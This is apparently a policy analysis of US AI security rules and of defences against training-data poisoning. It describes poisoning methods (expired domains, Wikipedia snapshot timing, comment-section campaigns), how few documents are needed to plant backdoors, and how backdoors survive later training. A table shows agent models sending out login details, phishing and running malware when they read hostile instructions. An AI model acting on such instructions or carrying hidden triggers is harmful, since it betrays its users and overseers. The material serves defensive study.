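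AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) concerns AI that the department buys, and could eventually bind companies. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, theft, tampering and insider threats, and then change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to a system's source code, weights and training data. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable models, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. But the Secretary also has to weigh the framework's benefits against the risk of slowing AI development, which gives contractors grounds to object to almost any requirement.

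The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute uses the term only in section 1513. The department's internal policy could still cover poisoning as a "supply chain attack".

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) pointed out that Congress set no deadline for the section 1513 framework or the contract rules. Congress asked only for a status update by June 16. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that this date had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the report. Public reporting does not establish whether the department delivered the update, the policy or the August review. Congress did not require the department to publish them, so the lack of public confirmation doesn't prove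 that it missed the dates.

Section 1533 also sets up a slower process, in which a team assesses the Defense Department's AI models. The team's assessment framework, which must include security requirements, is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team then has until 2028 to assess major systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), so a model bought in 2026 could be in use for about two years before the team examines it. Lawfare suggests that the department may apply the framework with less concern for safety than the statute implies, but describes cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon agree.

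The Congressional Research Service describes two further provisions for the intelligence agencies. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, but does not make that guidance binding. Section 6603 calls for policies on testing standards.

The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act may add more rules. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026, and Congress still had to agree on a final text. An earlier House Armed Services Committee draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. The House bill would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through 2035, which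 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Private operators

No general federal law makes private companies follow the AI security guidance, so the binding rules depend on the sector. The power grid has some of the strictest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes its cybersecurity standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. That probably includes a model that adjusts generators from a control room but not one that forecasts next month's demand. Companies must control changes to the software on those computers and manage the risk from suppliers, but the standards do not specifically require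 them to test models against poisoning or adversarial examples.

### Three cases

Suppose a company with 60 employees trains a model to find vehicles in Army drone footage. Some of the footage is sensitive but unclassified, so a standard contract clause requires the company to protect it using the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those requirements are mainly meant to keep the footage confidential. The company could meet all 110 and still deliver a model with a backdoor if someone had tampered with the public images it also used for training.

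Section 1532 of the defense act bars the Pentagon from acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver, so the company would probably lose the sale if it built on a Chinese open-weight model. Section 1513 does not bind the company until the department writes the rules. In the meantime, the Army can put its own terms about training data into the contract, and it has good reason to because it often does not own the AI it depends on. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which analyzes drone footage and other data. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army, so the military has less incentive to develop the expertise to understand the risks itself.

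A federal benefits agency that uses a model to recommend which disability claims to approve has more binding rules, including FISMA, NIST's controls and CISA's directives. The model is almost certainly high-impact, so the agency must also meet OMB's minimum practices. These practices mainly guard against wrong or unfair decisions. An agency could satisfy the testing requirement with ordinary accuracy tests that would miss a backdoor. If the agency uses a language model, its contract must also include terms from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), but those terms concern truthfulness and political neutrality rather than security. A state unemployment office with the same software would mostly answer to state law and the conditions on its federal grants.

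A city water utility that uses a model to set its chlorine dose faces the fewest binding rules, although a mistake could make people ill. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including computers and automation, every five years. The utility should therefore include the model in its assessment, but it largely decides what to do about the risks. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two trade associations challenged the policy, an appeals court put it on hold, and the EPA withdrew it. For the AI itself, the utility has only federal advice and whatever terms it can get from the vendor. A small city has little leverage over a large software company, so small utilities might get better terms by buying together.

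### Who checks

Inside government, the main check before a system is used is the authorizing official, a senior official who formally accepts the system's security risk. The official knows the system but works for the organization that wants to use it, and may be under pressure to approve it.

Inspectors general are more independent. FISMA requires each agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor the inspector general hires, to evaluate the agency's security program every year. The evaluators look at a sample of systems, so they may never examine a particular model. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, which may make their successors more cautious. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can audit any of these agencies, but it can't order them to follow its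 recommendations.

#### Contractors

The Pentagon has long let most contractors vouch for their own security. Phase 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies to have an outside assessor confirm that they met NIST's requirements. The Pentagon suspended the phase on July 13, as the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports.

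The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's Chief Information Officer, said more than half favored the pause and some reform. That isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies's better argument was that a certificate describes a company's security on one day, while threats keep changing. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. They have a financial stake in the answer, but Davies acknowledged that the department still has to resolve it.

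During the pause, contractors assess themselves, and the government assesses some of them directly. Contractors have some reason to report honestly because a company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted cybersecurity terms but didn't properly comply. This deterrent works best when contract terms are specific, since it would be hard to show that a company lied about "secure" training data if the contract never defined "secure".

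The pause also affects AI more directly, because Congress told the department to build the section 1513 framework as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC. Officials now have to add AI requirements to a program they are redesigning.

#### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

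In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards they need to check against are in place.

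These audits could help a federal customer if the auditors test for backdoors and stolen weights and share what they find. But the reported terms focus on whether models behave as intended, and include no requirement to publish results and no penalty for a company that fails. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Companies do the same with financial auditors, but those auditors have to follow public standards and answer to a regulator. Even a thorough audit of a model would not show whether a water utility had connected it safely to its pumps.

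The accord also leaves out important suppliers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on classified networks. Of these, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX were among the six companies at the December meeting, but Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection were not.

### How far organizations follow the guidance

No agency appears to publish a regular count of organizations that follow the AI security guidance. CISA can count downloads and the NSA can count partner agencies, but neither number would show whether an operator checked its training data. The best evidence is on compliance with related duties, and it is discouraging.

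In December 2023 the GAO found that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported using AI had gaps or errors in their required lists of AI uses. Gaps matter for security because an agency can't secure a model it doesn't know it has. A year later the GAO examined federal agencies' first assessments of AI risk in each critical infrastructure sector. None fully measured both the likelihood of an AI failure and the harm it could do. The GAO attributed this partly to incomplete guidance from Homeland Security.

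In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated the law on risk assessment and emergency planning. Some had never changed default passwords. The national rate could be lower, because the EPA may have picked utilities it already suspected. Still, small utilities probably comply less with voluntary AI guidance, since this law was mandatory and much simpler to meet than checking a model for poisoned data.

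### Voluntary or mandatory

Critics of voluntary guidance argue that it mostly helps organizations that already take security seriously. A utility that spends money on testing its model gets no credit for it, while a neighboring utility can skip the tests and charge less. If the untested system fails, the public suffers much of the harm.

Critics also doubt that CISA can persuade the rest. Its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 in 2025, and two officials who had led its secure-by-design campaign resigned that April. Experts told Geller that the White House's AI task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency has spent years building relationships with those operators, and advice depends on them much more than a law does.

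Defenders of guidance reply that AI changes too quickly for regulation. NIST updated its attack catalogue in March 2025, 14 months after the previous edition, while a contested regulation can take years. The argument is strongest for technical detail. Writing a particular defense against prompt injection into law would be unwise, because researchers may break it within months. The argument is weaker for basic duties such as recording where a model came from, which is likely to remain useful as attacks change. Congress was also able to name prompt injection in section 1512, five months after the White House left it out of the Action Plan.

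The defenders also argue that government purchasing makes advice binding. The government writes a safeguard into its contracts, suppliers adopt it, and other customers then get the safer product. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section will give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. Crowell & Moring also expected the section to influence the wider market.

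Guidance can become binding quickly if officials want it to. OMB issued its memorandum on unbiased AI in December 2025, and by May 8, 2026 the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) had turned it into mandatory contracting procedures. Security requirements have moved much more slowly. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that parts of the act that depend on new purchasing regulations may take two to four years or longer to take effect. Congress started CMMC in the fiscal 2020 act, and the Pentagon completed the rules in autumn 2025 but suspended the next phase less than a year later. The purchasing argument correctly describes how guidance can become binding, but on this record it overstates how often that happens.

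A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would combine the two approaches. It would set reporting requirements for companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, alongside voluntary security guidance. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies would have 72 hours to disclose a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to disclose a serious vulnerability. They would also have to describe their security measures and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. This division seems sensible because officials would learn which practices fail before deciding what to require. But the $100 million threshold would exclude the drone-imagery company, and the bill would not help the water utility.

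### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that the government add AI to its 16 critical infrastructure sectors and put CISA in charge of the new sector's cybersecurity. The sector would include developers, model weights, chips and data centers, according to the group's August 2026 report, which is described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report, argue that many sectors now rely on a few large models, so one attack could disrupt several at once. Maksimov favors CISA because it already manages eight sectors and works across government.

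Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that designation brings priority for federal help, including threat intelligence and incident response, often at no charge. He expects the government to cover the most advanced models eventually, though perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. The space and cloud computing industries have also asked for their own sectors.

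Designation as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself make any of the AI security guidance mandatory. Water already has that status, and its utilities can still ignore CISA's advice on AI. The main gain would be a clear federal lead for protecting the models that other sectors share, but agencies would fight over that role. Hayden predicted a turf war, with Commerce and the Treasury already prominent in AI policy. If CISA became the lead, it would have to serve some of the world's richest companies as well as small utilities. Unless Congress paid for more staff, it would have about 1,000 fewer people than at the start of 2025.

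## Protecting training data from poisoning

On May 22, 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain and New Zealand published advice on protecting the data AI systems learn from. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten general practices and then covers particular risks, including several kinds of poisoning. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, only encourages organizations to follow the advice.

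The advice works well against tampering with data after its owner has checked and signed it, but does much less against poison that was already in the data when it arrived. For this, the agencies suggest filters and extra clean data, but later experiments have found serious weaknesses in both.

### From source to training run

The 60-employee company that trains a model to find vehicles in Army drone footage also uses public images. If it followed the guidance, it would start by choosing its data sources. The agencies advise using only authoritative ones "to the extent possible". The company can trace the Army's footage to a particular aircraft and flight, but it has to decide how far to trust whoever collected the public images, and the agencies offer no test for that.

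Next, the company records where each image came from. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, which lets staff add entries but not secretly change old ones. Each entry commonly includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. If someone crops an image for training, staff record the cropped version as a new entry and note the change.

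The short code is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make two images that share one. But an intruder who can replace an image on a server may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it, so the company needs signatures as well. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. The agencies recommend signature standards that resist quantum computers, which might one day forge signatures made with older methods. (Developers can sign a finished model in much the same way.)

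When the company downloads a public dataset, it calculates each file's hash, compares it with the one the publisher supplied, and discards any file that doesn't match. Before every training run, including a small update to an existing model, it removes suspicious or inaccurate examples from the data. It also checks the database's certificate. If that check fails, the agencies say to stop the training and audit the whole database.

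The abort rule is one of the most specific in the guidance and probably one of the most useful, because engineers with a deadline would otherwise be tempted to blame a failed check on an expired certificate and continue training. Sometimes that explanation would be correct, so the company should expect to lose a few training days to false alarms.

The hash and signature checks compare data with an earlier version of itself. If a public image was already poisoned when the company first signed it, the image will pass every later check. An employee with a valid key can also sign poisoned data. In these cases, the ledger helps only after the poisoning is discovered. If the company learns a year later that one source was bad, it can find every image from that source and every model trained on those images, then retrain the models without them. A company with no ledger might have to throw out the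 whole dataset.

### The ten practices

This procedure relies mainly on the first three of the ten practices. Most of the others protect secrets, and help against poisoning only by keeping intruders away from the data.

| Practice | What the agencies advise | Value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose reliable sources and track provenance | Authoritative sources and a signed, append-only ledger | Keeps some poison out and helps owners trace the rest |
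| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transit | Hashes and checksums | Detects any change after the first hash |
| 3. Sign data | Quantum-resistant signatures on originals and revisions | Shows who approved each change |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | "Zero trust" networks, which check every request, and isolated areas for processing | Makes tampering harder while the data is in use |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Protection that matches the data's sensitivity; output usually gets the same classification as input | Reduces the number of people who can alter the data |
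| 6. Encrypt data | AES-256 or similar, in storage, in transit and during processing | Mainly protects secrecy, but hinders tampering in transit |
| 7. Store data securely | Devices that meet NIST's standard for encryption hardware and software | Keeps intruders from stored data and keys |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Masking personal details, adding statistical noise, or training across sites that keep their own data | Little; training across sites can make poison harder to find |
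| 9. Delete data securely | Erasing drives before reuse or disposal | None directly |
| 10. Reassess risks | Repeated assessments with NIST's frameworks | Can prompt owners to recheck their sources |

The fifth practice, ranking data by sensitivity, could mislead an owner who is worried about poisoning. If the drone company follows it, the company will protect the Army footage most strictly and the public images least, because the public images contain no secrets. But the public images are easier to poison, and the company trains the same model on both sets. It should also rank data by how much harm a tampered copy could do.

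### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The curators don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, so each user has to download them. When a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The agencies call this *split-view poisoning* because later users receive different images from the ones the curator saw.

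*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker could buy enough of a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for $60. In 2022 the researchers, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, looked up the domains in ten datasets and counted the images on those that had expired and were for sale. They chose the $1,000 budget to compare datasets. For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of it, because the curators had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domains had already expired.

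The team tested the effect of poisoning much less than 0.01% of a dataset. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. They could make the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and could make an image filter reject a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead of a picture. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

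Hashes fully protect against this attack if the curator's original image was clean and the user checks its hash. After hearing from the team, the curators of six datasets began to publish hashes of their images. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

Checking hashes also rejects images that website owners changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably resized or compressed most of the others, but a user who followed the agencies' advice would have to discard all 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft poisoned images that still match. Hashes also help only if users check them. Two older face datasets came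 with hashes, but nearly all the download tools didn't check them.

### Edits timed before a Wikipedia snapshot

Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers usually train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month on a known schedule. If a malicious edit is live when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it from the website minutes later. The agencies call this *frontrunning poisoning* and say an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

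Carlini and colleagues calculated that a well-timed edit would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles in the English edition of Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves. They used old snapshots to estimate how accurately an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article, and 18 months of editing history to estimate how long bad edits survive. About a third of removals took more than an hour.

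The 6.5% estimate assumes that nothing else stops the attacker. The researchers expected limits on rapid editing and bans on offending accounts to keep the real number lower, a caveat missing from the joint guidance. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia, and some other languages are easier targets. Estimates for Wikipedia in other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. An intelligence agency that trains a translation model on Wikipedia in a less widely used language should therefore be more concerned than the 6.5% estimate alone would warrant.

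Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order, or hold each snapshot back while volunteers review recent edits. The researchers estimate that giving volunteers a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits they catch from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits to rarely visited pages would still get through.

Users of Wikipedia's data can't do either of these things. The agencies tell them to choose snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but don't name one. Users could get some of the same protection by waiting for the next snapshot and dropping any passage that volunteers had since removed.

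### Web-crawled data

Developers train most large language models on web crawls, such as those published by the nonprofit Common Crawl. A crawler follows links and copies whatever it finds, and no curator reviews the pages. A developer can hash its copy of a page to detect later tampering with that copy. The hash can't show whether the page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. A big change between two crawls isn't suspicious in itself either, since the owner of a legitimate site may rewrite it completely.

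For this kind of data, the agencies recommend checking whether multiple sources agree. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues had suggested the idea but left the details to future work.

Agreement across websites is a reasonable test for captions and widely reported facts. It is much less useful for ordinary prose, since few paragraphs appear on many sites. It also discards rare material, such as the only web page that explains an old pump controller, which a water utility might need more than anything else in the crawl. A hundred websites may carry the same text because they all copied it from one source, in which case they provide no more evidence than that source does. The agencies also tell developers to remove duplicates, and a developer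 who does that before running the test will have no copies left to count.

An attacker may not need to own a website to poison the training data taken from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning is feasible through comment sections and other places where the public can post. A campaign that posted the same claim under articles on hundreds of respectable sites could look like broad agreement.

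In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, opponents of AI have started feeding junk pages and faulty code to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a cleaned-up web dataset, for the output of a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. The search found one page. FineWeb's filters are fairly good at removing such text, and a reproduction of them kept only 3% of the maze pages. By contrast, about 94% of the output from one tool for producing faulty code passed a reproduction of the filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, even though about two-thirds of an audited sample had defects. The filters checked whether the code looked acceptable, but finding the faults would have required running it or tracing its source.

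The agencies advise organizations that lack the resources to check data carefully to avoid web-crawled data until there is a way to establish trust in it. The drone company could follow this advice by licensing its extra images from a known supplier. A federal office that uses a commercial language model can't, because the developer has already trained the model on web data.

### Outnumbering bad examples

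To protect against misleading examples, the agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. The advice comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for programmers, but the agencies limit it to cases with few poisoned samples. Intuitively, if 250 documents in a million are poisoned, adding nine million clean ones should make them irrelevant.

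Five months later, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that intuition for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

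The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well on models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The percentage probably mattered little because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger.

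The team found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. This matters more to most agencies, which fine-tune models but rarely train one from scratch. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If an agency paid contractors to write 10,000 examples, a single dishonest contractor could supply enough poisoned ones to create a backdoor.

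The 250-document result has limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a disaster, and the largest model tested was small compared with commercial models. The study also assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training set, and it did not show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognize handwritten digits. In 500 of the training images, they put a white patch on a digit from 0 to 4 and labeled it "7". The model classified patched images of other digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4, without patches, to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

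Their explanation is that, from the poisoned images alone, the program could learn either that these digits count as 7s or that the patch means 7. The clean images rule out the first, so the program learns the second. The team saw a similar pattern in language models. In one test, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present and left the rate unchanged when the trigger was absent.

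The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor. This raises a concern about the agencies' suggestion to get more clean data through augmentation, which means making small variations of existing examples. An owner who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will make variations of those too, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works. Neither team tested augmentation, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

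Clarke and colleagues' work also means that a buyer should test a model trained on the final mix of data. The drone company might train a trial model on 5,000 purchased images, find nothing wrong, and then add the images to 100,000 of its own. The backdoor could appear only in a model trained on the combined set.

More clean data does help against some other kinds of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a language model's general quality. They found that Δ ≈ Cε^a, where Δ is the relative rise in the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. Lowering the poisoned share therefore reduces the damage.

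The share of poisoned examples also mattered in Draganov, Dur and colleagues' (2026) *Phantom Transfer*, an attack that makes a model view a chosen subject favorably. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Owners who fear junk or slanted data therefore have good reason to add clean examples, but they should not rely on this to prevent backdoors.

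### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Poisoned data in the first stage would matter much less if clean data in the later stages erased backdoors.

Some evidence suggests that later clean training can weaken or deactivate backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their backdoors, and that a short round of corrective examples removed most of the effect in some models. In the experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 examples, or 2% of those that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean training on comparisons then deactivated it.

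Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, used clean data for later training, and turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained a trigger, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

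Although 250 documents can make a model babble, a dangerous backdoor that survives later training probably takes many more. The 92.7% result used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, a rate of 0.1%, and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. With an artificial trigger, the figure was 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the artificial trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The attack got stronger as models grew from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same experiment at the size of the leading commercial models, and it would be unwise to assume that the trend stops.

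### Filtering

The remaining defense is to find and remove the poisoned documents. Suppose a developer has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, and miss 25 poisoned ones.

Only about one flagged document in 45 is poisoned. A reviewer spending two minutes on each flagged document would need around 340 hours to read them all, and might still not recognize the poison. Discarding everything the filter flags is usually better, and removes about 1% of the data, unless the filter wrongly flags material the developer needs. For example, a filter that looks for odd text may remove most of the equipment logs. New data can also look odd because of drift rather than an attack.

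This filter might be good enough against 250 poisoned documents, because the 25 it misses are fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents and get 250 through. The filter would have to catch more than 96% of those to leave fewer than 100. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, it would flag about 10 million clean documents to catch 225 poisoned ones.

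The 90% figure is also less reliable than it appears because it assumes that a filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a real filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Developers can also test a filter only against poison they already know about. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better than poison that imitated an agent's conversations. Such prose also gives a filter less to detect.

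Draganov and colleagues' attack got past all 11 data defenses they tried, even when they told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked or had a different model rewrite every example. In most of their tests, however, every example came from the poisoned source. This is like buying a whole dataset from a hostile supplier, which a buyer might have avoided by investigating the supplier. The researchers recommend checking provenance and auditing the finished model as well as filtering.

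The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods for web-scale data is impractical for now.

### What to ask suppliers

Buyers can seldom find poisoned data in a dataset someone else built, so the agencies suggest that they ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it.

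The agencies' other suggestion, that suppliers describe their filters and provide test results, is more useful. A buyer could ask the supplier to plant harmless test examples in a copy of the data and report how many the filter caught and how much clean data it discarded. The buyer could also ask whether the supplier can remove a single source and retrain, which would be hard without something like the ledger.

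A small water utility that buys a language model probably can't get answers to such questions. If it instead trains a simple model on its own chlorine readings, it knows which sensor produced each one and can send someone with a test kit to check any that look wrong.

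## Checking where a model came from and that it is unaltered

Most agencies and utilities obtain a finished model instead of training one, so they don't choose its training data, but they can still check who made the model and whether anyone has changed it since. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) recommends that organizations verify a model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and gives this task "high" priority. It gives only "medium" priority to having suppliers provide hashes or signatures for the model, which is odd because buyers need these to do the check.

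Suppose the federal benefits agency wants a language model to summarize disability claims. It plans to download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on its own servers. This lets the agency check both the supplier's paperwork and the model files. If it paid to use a commercial model over the internet instead, it would not receive the weights and would have to rely on the supplier's statements and the contract.

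### Choosing a supplier

The agency first has to decide whose copy of the model to download. Sites such as Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, carry official releases alongside versions compressed, merged or trained further by other people, any of whom could have tampered with the weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) advise buyers to prefer official releases that they can trace, and to ask the supplier which base model it started from and what it changed. The researchers also warn that a model's popularity is not evidence that it is safe.

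The supplier's country is a harder question because Chinese companies make several of the most popular open-weight models. NIST's AI center tested how one of them, DeepSeek's R1-0528, behaved as an agent when the material it read contained hostile instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of research on hidden behavior in AI agents, reports the results.

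| Model | Tried to send out login details | Tried to send phishing messages | Tried to download or run malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (average) | 4% | 3% | 4% |

DeepSeek's model did far worse than the leading American commercial models, but OpenAI's open-weight model did just as badly on phishing. The results therefore support testing any open-weight model before connecting it to email more than they support choosing a model by country. The center counted attempts even when the agent's tools blocked them, and it did not tailor its attacks to each model. It measured how easily an outsider could hijack the models, so its results can't show whether DeepSeek planted a backdoor. All of these models are more than a year old, so the agency should look for results on the version it plans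 to use.

The maker's country matters for other reasons too. An agency can enforce a contract against a company in California much more easily than against one in Hangzhou. A maker may also train a model to behave in ways that suit its own government. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such censorship might not matter when handling disability claims, but it would matter when summarizing news about Taiwan for an analyst.

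### The bill of materials

A buyer that wants to avoid Chinese models, or has to under section 1532 of the defense act, needs to know what a product was built on, because an American company may sell a model it made by further training a Chinese one. The buyer could find this out from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software.

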